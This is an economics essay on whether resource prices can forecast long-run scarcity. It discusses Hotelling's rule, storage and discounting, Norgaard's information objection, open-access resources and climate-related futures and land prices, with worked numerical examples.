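Forecasting prices by extending a trend has a mixed record. Simon himself described how, in 1976, the scientist Earl Cook fitted a curve to a recent rise in the price of mercury, which resumed its long fall almost immediately. In a more serious example from Krautkraemer, the real prices of many metals and fuels rose for much of the period from 1945 to the early 1980s. In 1982 the economist Margaret Slade suggested that these prices were following a U-shaped curve, as depletion began to outweigh improvements in technology. Most mineral prices then fell.

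Simon's defence was to use the longest record available. But the real price of oil has risen since 1900, so by the same rule, oil should become harder to get. The rule gives no single answer for copper, whose price has fallen relative to wages since 1800 but trended upwards relative to consumer prices since 1950.

### Flat prices and growing output

The world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year as in 1900, at similar real prices. Our World in Data takes this as evidence that people are not about to run out of these metals. It is good evidence that companies have so far found ways to offset the loss of their richest ores. Krautkraemer describes a refining method that made it profitable to use very poor copper ore, including material that earlier miners had left behind. The world also used about 250 billion barrels of oil between 1991 and 2000, yet its proved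 reserves grew slightly over that decade.

A flat price can't show how long better technology will keep offsetting poorer ore. Suppose that for a century poorer ore adds 2 percent a year to the cost of copper and better technology takes 2 percent off, so the price stays level. If technology then improves by only 1 percent a year, copper becomes about 64 percent more expensive over the next fifty years, and no one could have predicted that from the earlier prices. Simon expected technology to advance faster in future, which may be right, but past prices can't show whether it will.

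A fortyfold increase in copper use over about 120 years is growth of roughly 3 percent a year. If that continued, people would use about as much copper in the next 23 years as in all of earlier history. A low price today shows that copper is easy to get now, at the present rate of use.

Prices also leave out damage that nobody pays for. Fishing was one of the industries in which Barnett and Morse found falling costs. The world's sea catch then grew sixfold between 1950 and the end of the century, mainly because boats moved into waters that few had fished before. By then, an estimated 75 percent of fisheries were overfished, according to figures that Krautkraemer cites. Most of those fish had no owner who could hold them back for a higher price later, as a merchant can with wheat.

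## Can a price foresee scarcity decades away?

Merchants can store metal for later buyers, unlike fish in the open sea, but storing it for decades can cost too much. Suppose a tonne costs $200 now and everyone knows it will cost $1,000 in 30 years, because the best mines will be exhausted. At 5 percent interest, $1,000 in 30 years is worth $231 today (1,000 / 1.05^30). If storage were free, merchants would buy at $200 and today's price would rise. But if storage costs another 2 percent of the metal's value each year, the future tonne is worth only $131 today, so nobody stores it and today's price stays at $200.

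| Years until a tonne costs $1,000 | Worth today at 5% interest | Worth today if storage costs 2% a year as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $614 | $508 |
| 20 | $377 | $258 |
| 30 | $231 | $131 |
| 50 | $87 | $34 |
| 100 | $8 | $1 |

With storage costs, merchants will store the metal in anticipation of a fivefold price rise only if the rise is less than about 24 years away. A shortage in 2080 would affect today's price through storage only if the metal cost more than $7,700 by then.

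Futures do not help much over such long periods. Exchanges list crude oil contracts for delivery up to about ten years ahead, but nearly all the trading is in contracts for the next year or two. Someone convinced that oil will be scarce in 2050 can't buy futures for delivery that year. *Scarce or Abundant?* (Neumayer 2000), a survey of the economics of natural resources, cites two writers who suspected that resource traders look only 5 to 10 or 10 to 20 years ahead.

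### Mine owners as long-run storers

Ore and oil in the ground need no warehouse, so their owners can store them more cheaply than any merchant. In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling worked out how such owners would behave. The rent on a barrel is its price minus the cost of extracting it. Hotelling's rule is that this rent must rise at the rate of interest:

price in year t − extraction cost = (price now − extraction cost) × (1 + interest rate)^t.

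If oil sells for $30 a barrel and costs $20 to extract, the owner earns a rent of $10. At 5 percent interest, the rent must rise to $10.50 next year, so if extraction still costs $20, the price must be $30.50. Otherwise owners would pump more or less oil now until today's price adjusted.

The rule gives the rate at which the rent rises, but the starting price depends on how much oil there is and what will replace it. *On The Portents of Peak Oil* (Smith 2010) gives an example in which a fixed amount of oil costs $20 a barrel to extract, an unlimited substitute costs $100, interest is 10 percent, and demand grows by 1.5 percent a year. The price starts at $26.61 and reaches about $37 after ten years, $64 after twenty, and $100 after a little over 26, just as the oil runs out.

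In this market, today's price contains a forecast of physical depletion 26 years away, but that forecast adds only $6.61 to the $20 cost of extraction. Smith then supposes that a quarter of the oil turns out not to exist. By Hotelling's formula, the oil will run out about five years sooner, but today's price rises by only 15 percent, as much as US crude rose in October 2026 alone.

Today's price can also rise on news that oil will be easier to get in future. If owners learn that extraction will become 3 percent cheaper every year, waiting becomes more profitable, so they hold oil back and the price goes up. If the cost of extraction instead drops at once from $20 to $15, the price falls to $22.42. Smith calls the signal from prices, costs and rents "garbled".

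### Why the record fits poorly

Hotelling's rule seems to imply that minerals should become steadily more expensive, and most have not. The rule is hard to test because economists can't observe the rent directly, as mining companies publish their sales but seldom the cost of extracting the last tonne. According to Neumayer, the tests reached contradictory conclusions. Krautkraemer reports that most of them found falling rents, except for Douglas fir timber between 1940 and 1970.

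Changes in extraction costs explain part of the poor fit. Suppose oil sells for $60, of which $50 is the cost of extraction and $10 is rent. Over twenty years at 5 percent interest, the rent rises to $26.50, as the rule requires. If better drilling meanwhile halves the cost to $25, the price falls to about $52. *How well are resource prices likely to serve as indicators* (Lawn, 2004) uses a depletion model to show that a price can fall for a considerable time while the stock shrinks. In the model, the price fell further when owners discounted the future more heavily.

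New discoveries can lower the rent. If the rent starts at $10 and owners expect it to grow by 5 percent a year, it reaches $16.29 after ten years. A large unexpected find then halves it to $8.14. If this happens every decade, the rent is $5.40 after thirty years, even though owners expected it to rise every year.

Owners who fear losing their oil also sell it too early. A rent of $80 in thirty years is worth about $18.50 today to an owner who is sure of keeping the field. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that a new government will seize it, the same rent is worth only about $4. The owner therefore pumps faster, which leaves less oil for later and makes it cheaper now, so the low price reflects insecure property rather than plentiful oil.

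A failed test does not prove that owners ignore the future, since any of these conditions could be responsible. Smith adds that news keeps changing what owners expect, so past prices need not follow any single path, even if owners planned sensibly each time. But Neumayer quotes two researchers who thought that almost any path of real prices over the last century could be judged consistent with Hotelling's theory. If they are right, a level or falling price is weak evidence about how much of a resource is left.

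### Do the owners know?

Hotelling's rule also assumes that owners know how much of the resource there is. Norgaard (1990), in *Economic indicators of resource scarcity*, objected to the whole method on this ground. If owners are well informed about physical depletion and act on what they know, prices will reflect it, but then economists could simply ask the owners. If owners are badly informed, prices are as likely to reflect their ignorance as the truth. To tell which is true, economists would already have to know how scarce the resource is, which is what they were trying to learn from prices.

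*The Scarcity of Resource Economics* (Norgaard, 1986), an earlier version of the argument, applied it to production costs too. Barnett and Morse had explained falling costs in American mining by better technology. But costs can also fall because companies didn't know where the best deposits were and found them late. A 1944 study of the American oil industry had found that companies kept moving to new fields, where each well produced more than in the old ones. In that case, falling costs reflect what the companies hadn't known earlier as well as any progress in drilling.

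Farrow and Krautkraemer (1991) commented on Norgaard's article in the same journal, and Norgaard (1991) replied, both under the title *Economic indicators of resource scarcity*. According to Neumayer's summary, Norgaard replied that one can test only whether owners believe a resource is scarce. Krautkraemer later wrote that economic indicators reflect the information available at the time, which changes.

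These two positions are closer than they look, because a forecast is always a belief. People trust weather forecasts because they can compare thousands of old ones with what happened. Economists have done the same with futures prices up to a year ahead, but they can't do it for fifty-year forecasts, because each one takes half a century to check. Norgaard's objection is therefore weak against forecasts for next year's wheat but strong against forecasts for copper in 2080.

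His remark that we would "only have to ask one of them" is less convincing. It assumes that each owner knows the total, but in Hayek's account each miner knows only a little. Owners may also have reasons to mislead. Gerlagh and Liski (2014) study a seller who knows the size of the reserves but cannot prove it to the buyer. The seller can still reveal scarcity indirectly. A market could therefore reveal information that nobody would get, or believe, by asking.

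In *Imperfect Measures*, Tilton accepts that prices are a poor guide if the people who set them are ill informed. He thinks the important question is whether the market's collective judgement remains at odds for a long time with the best evidence available elsewhere. This test is reasonable, but applying it requires evidence other than prices, such as geologists' surveys.

### Is anything better than the price?

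Defenders of prices can also answer that prices only have to forecast scarcity better than the alternatives do. The most familiar alternative is to divide reserves by yearly production. Tilton's figures for 1999 showed enough silver for 17 years, lead for 21 and zinc for 25, even if mining never grew. By that measure, the world would have run out of silver by 2016, lead by 2020 and zinc by 2024. Mines still produce all three, because companies kept adding to their reserves.

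Counting everything in the earth's crust gives equally useless answers. The copper there would last 124 million years at the production rates of the late 1990s, but 313 years if production grew by 5 percent a year. Neither calculation includes the cost of extracting copper from ordinary rock.

Production costs have the opposite weakness, since they reflect only the deposits that companies are using now, while a price can also reflect what buyers and sellers expect. Neumayer gives the example of whaling, in which better hunting methods kept lowering the cost of each catch while some species dwindled.

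Many people instead try to predict the year when production will peak. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970, but he expected a peak of 3 billion barrels a year and the actual figure was 4.1 billion. He also expected world coal production to peak in 2150 at about 6.4 billion tonnes a year, a level it had already reached by 2007.

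Even a correct date for peak oil production would be hard to interpret, because good news and bad news can affect the peak in the same way. In Smith's main example, production peaks after 36 percent of the oil has been extracted. That figure falls to 21 percent if a quarter of the oil turns out not to exist, but also if extraction becomes cheaper.

Prices warn of long-run scarcity better than reserves or production costs do, but those are weak indicators. *Measuring natural resource scarcity*, an evaluation of Barnett and Morse's method, re-examined relative prices up to 1973 and concluded that such evidence alone could not settle whether resources were becoming scarcer. In *The Theory of Natural Resource Scarcity Indicators*, Stern recommends that researchers stop looking for a perfect indicator and instead study supply and demand directly, using scenarios for the future.

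### Missing owners and missing buyers

According to *Natural resource economics*, Hotelling recognized that a complete study would include forests and fish, but limited himself to "absolutely irreplaceable assets". For many resources, the more serious problem is that his analysis requires an owner who can refuse to sell, and they have no such owner.

Suppose ten farms share the same groundwater, and a farmer can earn $50 by pumping a certain amount now or $200 by pumping it in fifteen years. At 5 percent interest, the $200 is worth about $96 today, so a farmer with the water in a sealed tank would wait. But the neighbours can pump whatever the farmer leaves in the ground. If the ten farms end up sharing it equally, the farmer's share is worth less than $10 today, so all ten pump now. Their extra crops lower today's food price, and a reader might take the low price as a sign of lasting plenty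 when food is cheap because the water is being used up.

The passenger pigeon, an American bird that hunters sold for meat, similarly became extinct "with hardly a ripple in its commercial price", as Brown and Field (1978) noted in *Implications of Alternative Measures of Natural Resource Scarcity*. No hunter could profit by sparing a pigeon, and customers could switch to other meat, so they had little reason to pay more for the last birds. A price measures how much buyers want a good, and they may hardly miss a species as food even if its loss matters for other reasons.

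Soil usually has an owner. A farmer who lets it wash away will get less for the land, provided that buyers notice the damage, while a tenant with a one-year lease has little reason to care. Owners also have less incentive to prevent damage beyond their own farms. Krautkraemer describes how fertilizer running off American fields created a large "dead zone" where the Mississippi enters the Gulf of Mexico. Grain prices did not include the cost to people who fished there.

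The same goes for a stable climate. A power station pays for its coal, but it doesn't pay for the warming the coal causes unless the law requires it. Slade (1992) accepted that unpaid costs like this can hold market prices below their true level, but argued that they cannot make relative prices fall. This is right if the unpaid cost stays the same. If it grows, the market price can fall while the full cost rises. For example, if the price of a tonne of metal falls from $200 to $180 while the unpaid damage from producing it rises from $20 to $60, its full cost rises from $220 to $240.

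Future buyers are missing as well, since people not yet born can't bid for copper today, as Norgaard pointed out. Present owners will save it for them only if waiting is profitable at present interest rates. At 2 percent interest instead of 5, and with free storage, the tonne that will cost $1,000 in thirty years would be worth $552 today. Critics of market indicators, whose case Tilton summarizes, argue that today's prices would be higher if later generations could take part in the market, because people would discount the future less. Tilton replies that later generations' interests affect today's prices only as far as living people take them into account.

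### Warming in market prices

People trade things whose value depends on the climate, including temperature futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. For a July contract, the exchange adds up the number of degrees by which each day's average temperature that month exceeds 65 degrees Fahrenheit. Each degree in the total is worth $20, so a trader who buys a contract at 300 makes $600 if the total is 330.

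Schlenker and Taylor (2021), in *Market expectations of a warming climate*, compared the prices of weather contracts with climate models and weather records for eight American cities from 2001 to 2020. They mainly used prices from before each month began, when its weather was still unknown. Summer contracts became more expensive, and winter contracts, which pay out for cold, became cheaper. Both changed at about the rate climate models had predicted.

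The differences between cities and months in what traders expected matched the models more closely than the local weather records, which suggests that traders were not simply extending past temperatures. The exception was February in the north-eastern United States, where traders expected more cold. Newer research had linked this to Arctic air moving south, which the older models did not include. Schlenker and Taylor conclude that traders were following the science, including its latest findings.

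This is good evidence that traders can be well informed about a slow change, and it answers part of Norgaard's objection, because anyone can compare the prices with later temperatures. But the prices were for weather only weeks ahead, and no trader could buy a contract for July 2060. BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* pointed out that investors might recognize warming as it happens and still not believe the more extreme long-term scenarios. The exchange had also stopped trading in several other cities because too few people took part.

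Land lasts much longer than a futures contract, and it costs little to hold because it earns an income every year. An acre that earns $100 a year forever is worth $2,000 at 5 percent interest. If buyers expect a hotter climate to halve that income after thirty years, the acre is worth about $1,770, or 12 percent less. But even land prices should respond only weakly to very distant damage. If buyers expect the acre to earn nothing after sixty years, it loses only about 5 percent of its value today.

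Schlenker and Taylor cite a 2018 study by Severen, Costello and Deschênes that found farmland prices include expectations about climate change. Other work they cite found that the prices of houses and local government bonds reflect rising seas. Share prices seem slower to adjust, since a 2019 study by Hong and others found that they respond too little to the effect of predictable climate trends on companies' profits.

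Even a correct farmland price is hard to read as a forecast of food scarcity. If heat will ruin the harvest in one region, land there should become cheaper. If heat will reduce harvests worldwide, food will become more expensive, and land that can still grow crops may be worth more. The average land price might therefore hardly change, even if buyers everywhere expected a food shortage.

Crop futures measure the price of food more directly, but they cover only the next few harvests. Traders who expect warming to cut maize yields by a third by 2060 have no reason to pay more for next December's maize. Each year, they will pay more only if they expect the coming harvest to be poor.
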